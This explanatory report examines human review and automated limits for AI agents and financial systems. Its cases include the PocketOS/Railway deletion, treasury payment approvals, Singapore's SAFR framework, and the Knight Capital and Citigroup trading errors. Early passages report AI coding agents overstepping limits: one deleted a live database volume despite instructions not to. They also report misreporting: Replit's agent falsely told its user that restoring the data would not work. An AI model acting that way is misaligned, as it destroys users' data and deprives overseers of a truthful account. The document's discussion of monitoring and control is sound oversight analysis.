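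Crane complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token led users towards the broadest kind. The two are partly discussing different restrictions. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or project, while Crane wanted tokens limited to certain operations. A token confined to the test environment would probably have saved the live data, but Crane's proposal would have been safer, because a token that can only manage domain names can't delete a volume in any environment.

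Deleting the volume also deleted its ordinary backups. Railway kept disaster backups at another site, but after the deletion the customer's screen made backups look unavailable. The data was recoverable throughout the weekend, but nobody had told Crane, so his customers worked by hand. In the best-known earlier case, in July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, and that he then recovered it manually. After a deletion, people need a reliable way to find out what can be restored, and the agent that caused the damage is a poor source.

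### Who accepted responsibility

Railway accepted some of the responsibility. Abdelwahab acknowledged that the API lacked the protection found elsewhere in Railway's product and that the token process was unclear. Cooper's statement to ABC News placed more responsibility on the customer, describing a "rogue customer AI" that had a fully permissioned token and used an outdated part of the system.

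Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and said he had contacted lawyers. He had some grounds for blaming Cursor, which advertised protections against destructive actions and recommended human approval for privileged ones. But PocketOS had also left a powerful token where an agent could find it, and its only other usable backup was three months old. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

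Crane emphasized a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. A language model will write a plausible explanation when someone asks for one, so the text is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. It also doesn't make the agent accountable, because the agent bears no consequences. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion by his company's agent "unacceptable", and NDTV (2025) reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

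### Backups, restricted permissions and undo

A request for approval would have helped PocketOS only if the person answering understood it. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers that did not show the volume held live data. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name, which would at least require them to look at what they were about to delete. For frequent decisions, though, protections that work when nobody is paying attention are usually better.

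Restricted permissions are the strongest of these safeguards because they apply before any harm is done and don't depend on the agent's judgement. Cursor's agent carried out a destructive action despite written instructions not to. *Agent-Native Applications* therefore places permission enforcement outside the agent and uses human checkpoints for the actions that are still permitted. The main drawback is inconvenience. Someone has to anticipate what each agent will need, and when a narrow access token blocks legitimate work, it is tempting to issue a broad one.

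An undo period gives people more time to review a decision. Before the PocketOS incident, a person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but software that used the API had no such period. This difference had already affected another customer, whose volume was deleted on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explains that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour period to the API, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

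Two days to undo a deletion is enough only if somebody notices it in that time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the chance to undo it ends at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before staff return on Monday. A delay should therefore come with an alert to someone on duty, and it should be longer for data that nobody looks at every day.

Backups help even after the time for review has passed, but restoring one loses any changes made since it was created, which for PocketOS meant three months of reservations. Backups must also be stored where the agent can't access them, so that it can't delete them along with the original data.

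None of these measures can take back an email or a leaked password, so some actions still need approval. There may be few enough of them for people to review properly. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's public API, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. If developers had to approve only those, someone who now sees 100 prompts would see about one. But irreversible actions are hard to identify. Deleting a Railway volume was reversible from the dashboard and, as far as customers could tell, permanent through the API, so a list of dangerous actions would have had to distinguish between the two ways of deleting it.

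### Time-to-review-and-patch

When agents act without approval, it matters how quickly people respond to warnings about them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that AI developers report this response time for the agents they use in their own research. The paper calls it "time-to-review-and-patch". Companies would disclose it to the government, in public reports, or both.

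The measure adds the time from an agent's action to an automatic warning, from the warning to human review, and from review to a remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, a person started reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after the review began. Waiting for a reviewer took only three minutes of a total of up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, so hiring more reviewers would have made almost no difference unless they could also have reached a decision sooner.

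How long a review can safely take depends largely on whether the agent keeps working in the meantime. If it does, it may cause further harm before the reviewer responds, and 2.5 hours is a long time for software that can delete a database in seconds. If a warning pauses the agent automatically, the reviewer can take those hours, though some work is lost. This pause is the D of the Electric Elves model, and it is worthwhile when false alarms are rare.

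Pistillo and colleagues also want governments to treat rising response times as a sign that reviewers are overloaded. Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of agent activity a week, selected from roughly 100,000 that its monitors flag. At that rate, reviewing 5,000 warnings from a single incident would take 100 weeks. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows whether they could work fast enough.

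A company could improve its response time without becoming safer, by setting its monitors to raise fewer warnings or by closing cases after a glance. The proposal therefore pairs response time with a second measure, the share of planted flaws that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. AI companies have already let outsiders test their monitors in this way. According to Pistillo and colleagues, none has published a comparable test of the people who review the warnings.

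## Corporate treasury: payments and hedges that can wait for approval

A company's treasury department makes sure the company has enough cash, in the right accounts and currencies, to pay what it owes. Most treasury decisions can wait for hours or days, and they come less often than requests from coding agents, which may ask for approval a hundred times in a session. Treasury should therefore be one of the settings where human review is most likely to work.

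Treasury staff usually start the day by working out the cash position, which is the total balance across the company's bank accounts. They forecast what will come in and go out, release payments, and borrow to cover any shortfall or invest any surplus. They also hedge against currency movements. For example, a British company that will owe €10 million in three months can agree now on a price for those euros, so that a rise in the euro doesn't raise its costs.

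The times below are typical, and they vary with the company and its banks.

| Decision | How often | How long it can wait | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the cash position | Daily | A few hours | Yes, by recalculating |
| Cash forecast | Weekly or monthly | Days | Yes, though borrowing based on it may be costly to unwind |
| Paying a supplier | Daily, in batches | Until the bank's deadline on the due date | Easily before release; afterwards the recipient usually has to agree |
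| Changing a supplier's bank details | Several times a month | Until the next payment to that supplier | Yes, until that payment goes out |
| Moving cash between the company's own accounts | Daily | Until the bank's deadline | Usually by the next day |
| Currency hedge | Weekly or monthly | Hours or days, though a dealer's quote may last only seconds | With an opposite trade, at the new market price |
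| Drawing on a credit line | A few times a year | Days | By repaying, sometimes with a fee |

Changing a supplier's bank details may be the riskiest decision in the table, even though it looks like clerical work. Once a fraudster gets a false account number into the supplier's record, the company can pay the right amount on a genuine invoice and still send the money to the fraudster. The company often has weeks to phone the supplier before a payment goes out.

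### Cut-off times and the cost of a day's delay

A cut-off time is the latest a bank will accept an instruction for payment that day. In CHAPS, the Bank of England's system for large sterling payments, banks must send customers' payments by 5:40 p.m., so they set earlier deadlines for customers. A London company paying in yen may have to instruct its bank the day before the payment is due, because Tokyo's business day is nearly over when London's begins.

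Missing a payment cut-off often costs little. If the telephone check on a $20 million payment isn't finished in time, and the company pays a day late and owes interest at 5% a year, the delay costs about $2,740. Paying a fraudster could cost the full $20 million. Holding the payment is therefore worthwhile if the extra day has more than a one in 7,300 chance of preventing that loss.

A late payment can sometimes do serious harm. If the $20 million repays a loan, missing the date may put the company in default and allow other lenders to demand repayment too. Many loan agreements allow a few days' grace, but the treasurer needs to know in advance which ones don't. Instant payments settle within seconds at any hour, so there is almost no time to recall a mistake after release.

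### Dual control

Most large companies don't let one employee make a payment alone. Under dual control, one person prepares the payment and another, with a separate login, releases it. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and the second person has a chance to notice a wrong digit. Very large payments may need a third person.

An AI agent weakens two-person control over payments even if a person gives the final approval. When the agent prepares a payment and an employee releases it, only one person is involved. *Automating Treasury Decisions With AI & Human Oversight*, published by the treasury software company Kyriba, recommends dual approval for material or unfamiliar actions, which would bring the second person back. Configuring an agent is much like writing the payment instruction, and the paper also recommends that whoever does it should not be the only one approving the agent's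 proposals.

The approval must also apply to the payment that goes out. If an employee approves $2 million to one account and the agent then changes the account number, the employee never approved the payment that goes out. According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*, finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI system and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account, so any later change requires a new approval.

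### Kyriba's four modes

Treasuries also have to decide which processes need a person at all. Kyriba's *Human-in-the-loop*, by two of the company's executives, proposes sorting processes into four modes based on how often they run and their strategic importance, meaning the damage to cash, compliance, reputation or executive decisions if they fail.

| Mode | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
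| Human-owned | People do the work and decide, and AI may supply information | Negotiating a new credit facility |
| Human-led with AI assistance | AI prepares a draft, and a person corrects and approves it | Cash forecasts |
| AI-executed under human supervision | AI runs the process, and people review exceptions | Spotting unusual payments |
| AI-autonomous but auditable | AI does everything within strict limits and keeps a full record | Matching bank entries to the company's books |

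The scheme helps decide where to spend reviewers' time. Frequency shows how much work review would create, and importance shows how much harm an error could do. This helps when there are too many decisions to review, but not when decisions are made too fast for anyone to review them.

Suppose a company makes two kinds of $5 million payment, each about once a quarter and equally serious if it fails. One is a tax payment that staff have expected for weeks. The other is a margin call, a demand for collateral on a derivative, due in two hours. Both fall in the same mode on Kyriba's two dimensions, but for the margin call the company needs someone on duty who can approve it, or a limit set in advance that lets the software pay.

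The two dimensions also leave out whether the company can undo a mistake. Importance could cover this, since a reversible mistake does less harm, but only if whoever scores the process remembers to consider it. Kyriba's *Automating Treasury Decisions* page uses four factors (frequency, the amount at stake, the stability of the process and regulatory sensitivity) and requires extra review before irreversible actions in new situations, but it has no factor for how long a decision can wait.

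In the newsletter article *Regulators Across the Globe Aligning on AI Policy*, Glenn Hopper scores a process on the size and frequency of possible failures and on whether someone can catch and reverse the damage in time. Hopper, who advises finance teams and was promoting a book on the subject, also considers how quickly a person can verify the output. One client has an agent combine the accounts of more than a dozen business entities, which used to take a day each month. A person can check the finished workbook against known figures, and no money moves. For payments, Hopper's agent prepares the transfer and a person releases it.

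Kyriba's sample table of permissions shows why the missing decision window matters. The agent may flag a suspicious payment by itself but needs approval to suspend it. If the alert comes ten minutes before the cut-off and nobody sees it, the payment could go out. Elsewhere on the page, Kyriba says a person should investigate an unusual payment before its release, which would amount to an automatic hold. That is the better rule for most payments because, as with nuclear safety systems, erring on the side of caution usually does less harm. The exceptions are payments for which one missed deadline means default.

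### A hedge approved in nine seconds

J.P. Morgan, which sells treasury services to companies, describes a fictional treasurer in London. Overnight, an AI system has detected that a supplier switched the currency of its invoices, which would leave the company with a $2.3 million currency mismatch over the quarter. The system proposes a 90-day rolling hedge, gets three quotes and queues the trade. At 6:47 a.m. the treasurer sees a two-sentence summary with a confidence interval, an audit trail and a choice to approve, override or escalate. The treasurer approves the trade after nine seconds.

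At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the treasurer could read 36 words in nine seconds. That is enough time to read the summary and perhaps notice an absurd amount, but not to open the invoices, compare the three quotes or ask the supplier whether the currency really changed. J.P. Morgan explains that the quick approval was possible because the hedge fell within limits that the company had authorised in advance. Most of the human judgment therefore went into setting those limits.

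The approval could still catch errors that the limits miss. Suppose the company owes euros and the software sells euros when it should buy them. The trade is the permitted size, but it doubles the exposure instead of removing it. A treasurer could catch this in nine seconds if the screen showed the company's position before and after the trade. If the screen showed only "hedge supplier exposure, $2.3 million, within policy", the treasurer would probably approve the wrong trade just as quickly.

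The treasurer also did not need to hurry. The quotes may expire in seconds, but the company can ask for new ones. If the exchange rate typically moves 0.5% in a day, waiting until the next morning would change the value of a $2.3 million exposure by about $11,500, and the change is about as likely to be a gain as a loss. A phone call to the supplier would take a few minutes.

J.P. Morgan's finance chief reviews a decision more thoroughly. In 12% of 4,000 simulated scenarios, the company breaks a condition of its loans within 60 days, and the AI recommends drawing on a credit line. The finance chief thinks the AI's assumptions about working capital look out of date and refers the matter to the weekly risk committee. The finance chief has knowledge that the model may lack, and a few days to use it. Waiting is also risky, because a bank may become less willing to lend as the company's position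 worsens, but a delay of one week out of 60 days is probably acceptable.

In an intermediate case, the software alerts the treasurer that an invoice may be forged and requests approval to hold the payment. As in Kyriba's table, the cautious action needs a person's consent. If the treasurer can't be reached, the software should hold the payment without approval.

### Three approvals of a mistaken $894 million payment

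Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders in August 2020 shows how several people can approve a large payment and all miss the same mistake. Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August it meant to send them about $7.8 million in interest, but it sent almost $894 million, enough to repay the whole loan. Nearly all of that was Citibank's own money.

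Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan described the cause in a February 2021 decision. The transaction was awkward to enter in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, so staff entered it as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. To keep the principal inside the bank, they then had to divert it to an internal account by overriding three fields, "principal", "front" and "fund". They changed only "principal".

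Citibank required three people to process such a payment. A contractor in India entered it, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware approved it, noting that the principal was going to the internal account. All three thought that filling in one field was enough to send it there. The software displayed a warning that money was about to leave the bank but didn't show the amount, and everyone expected some money to leave because the interest was due. Staff discovered the error the next day.

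The three reviewers shared a mistaken belief about the software, so the second and third reviews added almost nothing. More time with the same screen would probably not have helped either. They needed to see the total about to leave the bank, which was about 115 times the amount they expected.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it under a New York rule that protects creditors who receive a mistaken payment of a debt without knowing about the mistake. In September 2022, after two years in court, a federal appeals court overturned the decision and ruled for Citibank. It held that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked about the payment, and that the rule didn't apply because the loan was not due until 2023.

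The litigation settled who could keep the money, but not who inside Citibank should be held accountable for the error. In October 2020, the US bank regulator fined Citibank $400 million for long-standing weaknesses in its risk management and controls, not for the Revlon payment itself.

### The $81 trillion credit

Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, made a larger but much less harmful mistake in April 2024. It credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported in February 2025. An employee was using a rarely used backup screen whose amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros that the employee should have deleted. Neither that employee nor the colleague who checked the entry noticed the error. A third employee caught it about 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later.

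No money left the bank, and Citigroup said its other controls would have stopped any from leaving. The decision window was still open after the approval failed because the credit existed only in the bank's own records. The Revlon money had already gone to other institutions, so finding the error the next morning was too late to prevent a dispute.

An automatic limit should also have been easy to set. The credit was more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets of about $2.4 trillion. Software can reject such an amount without understanding the payment, and fatigue doesn't affect it. A limit based on the expected interest would have stopped the Revlon payment too.

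AI did not make either error, but an agent could cause review to fail in the same way. If it misunderstood the three fields and wrote "interest paid, principal kept in the bank" in its summary, the approver would start with the same false belief that Citibank's staff had. The approval screen should therefore take the amount and destination directly from the payment instruction.

### How many companies use finance agents

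The best recent figures come from a survey by the market research firm IDC, which Cyprus Mail reported in December 2026. IDC found that 24% of organisations have AI agents in production in finance, and that finance respondents have introduced agents into 56% of their processes. The second figure presumably includes trials or leaves out companies without agents, because an average across all organisations that counted only agents in production could not exceed 24%.

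Other surveys differ widely because they measure different things. Kyriba reports that 92% of finance chiefs already use AI in their operations, which could mean anything from a chatbot to a fraud detector. J.P. Morgan, citing a February 2026 Bloomberg report, says that half of large global companies have no AI in their treasury departments. It also cites a 2025 survey by the European Association of Corporate Treasurers, in which the top technology priority was real-time reporting and dashboards. Many treasurers still seem to be trying to get a current view of their cash, which an agent would need to move it safely.

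IDC also found that 70 to 74% of finance and accounting respondents, depending on the task, either review only exceptions or keep a person involved in most decisions. This figure combines companies that check nearly everything with companies that check only what the software flags.

Reviewing exceptions works only if there are few of them and they are worth reading. If a company makes 2,000 payments a day and its software flags 2% of them, reviewing the 40 exceptions at 15 minutes each takes ten hours. If the company makes the software more cautious and it flags 5%, reviewing the 100 exceptions takes 25 hours. HelloFresh, a Kyriba customer with almost $8 billion in revenue, runs its group treasury with a director and two direct reports. Three people who can each spare two hours a day could review 24 exceptions a day.

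Most flags would also be false alarms. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, this company gets one fraudulent payment every five working days and, at the 2% rate, 200 flags. Even if the software catches every fraud, a reviewer sees 199 harmless payments for each fraudulent one. IDC warns that reviewers can be overloaded with alerts and can lose vigilance after long periods without trouble. J.P. Morgan also acknowledges that "exception overload" could lead staff to approve payments without looking. IDC suggests grouping related alerts into one case, keeping prominent warnings for real exceptions, and showing the original document beside the AI's account of it.

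Cost is another reason to reduce the number of reviews. In a Business Times opinion article, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. Pan argues that banks should be able to say what risk each checkpoint reduces and gather evidence of whether it does. A control against rare fraud will rarely find any, so planting errors would again be a better test than measuring how often reviewers intervene.

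IDC expects companies to move gradually from approving transactions to designing and monitoring the process. That makes sense for matching bank entries, where staff can correct a mistake a week later. It makes less sense for large payments to new recipients, because the money may be gone by the time staff notice a pattern.

### Singapore's guidelines and its framework for agents

On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which set out its expectations for all financial institutions. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks with clear accountability, and controls should be proportionate to the risk. The first expectations apply from October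 2027 and the rest, including human oversight, from October 2028. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance about AI agents.

The guidelines hold financial institutions accountable for AI that outside companies build or run for them, and require them to keep an inventory of their AI uses that identifies the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

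The other document, published in July 2026, deals directly with agents. It sets out Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that MAS developed with banks and technology companies. SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes four parts. The system first confirms that the agent is registered, then retrieves the relevant rules from a repository, which may include company policy, regulations and the customer's instructions. A "disposition engine" applies the rules, and a log that nobody can secretly alter records the result.

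The engine can deny an action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or "observe" it, which, according to Fintech News Singapore, means letting it proceed but flagging it for monitoring. A $30,000 payment to a known supplier might go through automatically, while a $20 million payment to a new account would go to a person. Each institution must still decide how long an escalated payment should wait and what happens if nobody answers.

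SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't indicate what future guidance will require. Hopper therefore overstates SAFR's status by presenting it as a boundary that a regulator has drawn. Hopper also treats payments, wealth advice and client engagement as SAFR's three categories of activity, when they are the fields where companies have tried it out.

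A planned trial will bring the framework closer to corporate treasuries. In November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced a sandbox, a supervised test environment, in which agents could monitor a company's cash and upcoming payments and decide when to move money. According to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, companies would set their agents' mandates, and banks would set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction. Two organisations would then check the same payment against separate rules, which is more independent than having a second employee look at the same screen. Chia also asked who is responsible if an agent makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions, which will need to be settled before the trial moves real money.

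### Who answers inside the company

The employee who approved a bad payment is the easiest person to blame, because the log contains their name and the time of approval. Blaming them is fair if they had the information and time to see the problem but ignored it, and unfair if the screen hid it, as in the Revlon payment, or if they had 40 exceptions to clear before four o'clock.

A treasurer who sets limits instead of approving each payment makes fewer decisions, but each has much greater effect. If the treasurer lets software pay any approved supplier up to $50,000, 400 such payments can move $20 million without anyone's approval. The treasurer should also cap the daily total and answer for the payments that the limits allow. Approving a policy once a year leaves plenty of time for review, so the treasurer can't claim there was too little time to decide.

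The finance chief is accountable for whether the controls work as a whole. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the United States must personally certify its financial reports and take responsibility for the related internal controls. Knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. A single payment error doesn't make the certification false, but a finance chief who knows that staff approve exceptions without reading them would struggle to call that approval an effective control.

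Britain goes further for banks, insurers and most other regulated financial firms. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can punish the manager personally, but only if they show that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken. The regime covers senior managers at a manufacturer's bank but not the manufacturer's own treasurer.

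A case at the British bank TSB suggests how this could apply to AI. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many couldn't use their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly managed the supplier that built and ran the platform. A manager who accepts a vendor's assurances about an AI agent without testing them could face a similar finding. A law firm writing on Mondaq expects regulators to hold firms and their senior managers responsible for the AI they choose, and warns that knowledge of these systems is often scattered across departments.

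The company will often bear the loss, no matter who inside it is accountable. Under US commercial law, a business customer generally can't recover a payment from its bank if the instruction passed a reasonable security check that the two had agreed on. An agent using the company's valid credentials would normally pass this check. Some American banks are also changing their agreements to make users responsible for what their agents do, according to The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be ‘let loose’ on customers’ life savings*.

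### Dividing accountability in layers

J.P. Morgan asks who is accountable when an agent moves $340 million at 3 a.m. and something goes wrong. The company might first ask whether the transfer could wait until staff arrived at eight. It proposes layers of accountability. The builder answers for what the system can do, the risk function for the policy limits, and a senior manager for the governance that connects them, while the agent is "accountable to its audit log".

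Making the agent one of the accountable layers is a mistake, since an agent bears no consequences. The other layers sensibly divide the work according to what each party knows best. The builder should answer for how the model behaves with unfamiliar data, and the risk function should answer for how much the company can afford to lose.

An error can occur without any one layer being clearly responsible. In the Revlon payment, $894 million left the bank by mistake, yet each layer could truthfully defend itself. The software's builder could say that the software followed the instructions staff had entered. The risk function could say that it required three approvals and got them. A senior manager could point to a written procedure that correctly told staff to change all three fields.

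The proposal therefore works only if the senior manager answers for the result, including problems that no other layer owns, and has the power to fix them by changing a confusing screen, hiring reviewers or switching the agent off. The layers also omit the person who clicks "approve". Without a defined role, that person is likely to get the blame by default, so the company should state in advance what the approver must check. For the nine-second hedge, the approver might have to check the direction of the trade and whether the exposure is real, and would need enough time to phone the supplier.

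## Automated trading and instant payments: finance that moves faster than approval

A treasurer usually has hours to approve a payment. A stockbroker's software can make more than a thousand trades in a second, and a bank in the euro area must complete an instant payment within ten seconds. Nobody can review these actions one by one, so review has to come at an earlier, slower step. A broker can spend weeks testing new trading software, and a customer can think overnight before sending a payment.

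### Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading

The American broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software traded 397 million shares by mistake, which cost the firm more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case against Knight by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

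Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop once it had traded enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without checking that Power Peg still worked. In 2012 it wrote new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Seven of the router's eight servers received the new code. On the eighth, the setting started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it had traded enough shares.

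| When | What happened | What a person could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 to 2005 | Knight retires Power Peg, leaves it on the servers and moves its counter | Delete the old code, or retest it |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician misses one of the eight servers | Compare the servers before 1 August |
| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Knight's systems send staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Read one and keep the router offline |
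| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and senior staff see large positions building up in one account | Disconnect the router |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven working servers, which then develop the same fault | Disconnect the router before trying to repair it |

Comparing the servers was Knight's best chance to catch the error. It took no special insight, and staff had several days to do it, but Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check. The emails were a weaker chance than they seem in hindsight, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and the name of a function retired nine years earlier may have meant little to anyone who opened one.

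After 9:30 the router made about 1,500 trades a second. Having a person approve each of the 212 customer orders would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with them. A person could still have stopped the router. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so if it grew steadily, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have kept the loss to roughly $50 million.

The staff who saw the positions were using a monitoring screen that didn't show the account's limit, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these positions had come from. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading, although disconnecting it didn't require a diagnosis. American reactor operators learned after Three Mile Island to respond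 to instrument readings before they know the cause, and a broker could do the same with a rule such as "if this account passes $50 million, disconnect".

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC acted only against the firm in this case, not the technician who missed the server, and it criticised Knight for letting so much depend on one person's work. It also faulted the annual certification, in which the chief executive attested that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rules, not that it complied. The penalty was under 3% of the loss. Knight's shareholders lost far more than the penalty, because the firm needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year.

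### Limits, stop switches and market pauses

The market access rule (rule 15c3-5), which Knight broke, dates from 2010 and requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. The SEC (2013) described the Knight case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

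A limit on the total position would have stopped Knight, but a limit on the size of each order would not have, because its average trade was about 100 shares. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The firm ended with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, so at the average pace it would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

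In the EU, the main law is the MiFID II directive, with detailed technical standards in RTS 6. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, lists the checks that firms must normally apply before sending an order. These checks cap the order's price, value and volume, the number of messages the firm sends, and how often a strategy can repeat itself. ESMA also expects a firm that splits an order to keep a running total of the pieces and compare it with the original, which is the check Power Peg had lost. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the software has already sent orders for 1,000, the check should block the next one.

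EU firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. Someone has to decide to use it, so the rules require live monitoring by both the trader and an independent risk team, with alerts within five seconds. At Knight's pace, five seconds would have added about $12 million of positions, which the firm could have survived. But a kill function can't reverse completed trades. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, and the firm had to keep or sell the rest. Stopping also leaves customers' orders unfilled and may interrupt a hedge halfway through.

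Exchanges can also stop trading for everyone. In the United States, before 3:25 p.m., the whole market pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. A separate rule, introduced in 2013, pauses a single stock for five minutes if its price stays outside a set band. These pauses give people time to find out what has happened and decide whether they still want to trade.

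A market-wide pause wouldn't have helped with Knight. Its router was buying some stocks and selling others, in 154 companies out of thousands, so the error barely moved the index. Pauses for single stocks might have caught part of it, because the prices of 37 of those stocks moved by more than 10%.

Pauses can also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before trading stops. In January 2016, China introduced a system that paused trading across the market after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the system. The American pauses worked more smoothly in March 2020, when the market hit the 7% threshold on four days. The narrow gap between China's thresholds probably explains part of the difference, since traders who came back after the first pause knew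 that another 2% fall would end trading for the day.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the order form's field for units of a share index instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

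Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader's own check failed. One field on the screen should have shown the order's value, but the price feed was down, so the software used a price of minus 1 and the field showed minus 58 million. That looked close enough to the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

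At 8:56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A final window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

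After a few more rejections, orders worth $189 billion reached an algorithm designed to sell the shares gradually over the day. Automatic controls suspended $163 billion of the orders during execution, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

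The people monitoring the trades were no faster than the trader. The trader noticed the error at 9:07, on seeing a large and growing short position in European stocks, and needed another three and a half minutes and several attempts to cancel the order. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders but escalated none. While prices fell, that desk phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why. A second team's system had filtered out most of the alerts. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

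The FCA fined Citigroup's London broker £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The regulators treated the typing error as the immediate cause and penalised the firm for the controls that should have caught it. The PRA had repeatedly raised concerns about the firm's trading controls since 2018. In May of that year, a missed alert led to a $2.7 million loss. Staff dealt with one half of a rejected pair of trades but didn't see the other half until after the market's closing auction, partly because their system didn't rank alerts by size.

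### Why a warning is weaker than a hard limit

Reading 711 warnings at two seconds each takes almost 24 minutes, longer than the whole incident. Yet the trader was under little time pressure. The algorithm was going to sell the shares over the rest of the day, so a five-minute pause to check the order would have made little difference. The window displaying the warnings just made them much easier to dismiss than to read.

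A warning also relies on the person who made a mistake to recognise it, usually moments after making it. The Citigroup trader had just seen the expected number and had a reason to think the warnings were wrong. A hard limit works regardless of what the trader believes.

Under ESMA's strict definition, a block isn't hard if the trader or the trading desk can override it, and traders must not get round a hard block by splitting the order. Changing the limit should involve the risk and compliance teams. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends making dismissal take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. That might have worked on 2 May, since having to enter the value in dollars would have given the trader another chance to notice the wrong field.

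Hard limits have to apply to the right amounts and at the right desks. Citigroup capped each stock in an order at $2 billion, but the mistaken order averaged about $1.3 billion a stock, and the hard blocks stopped only 58 of the 349 stocks. The London desk lacked a cap on an order's total value, which the New York desk had used since 2013. Citigroup added a $4 billion cap in London eleven days after the error.

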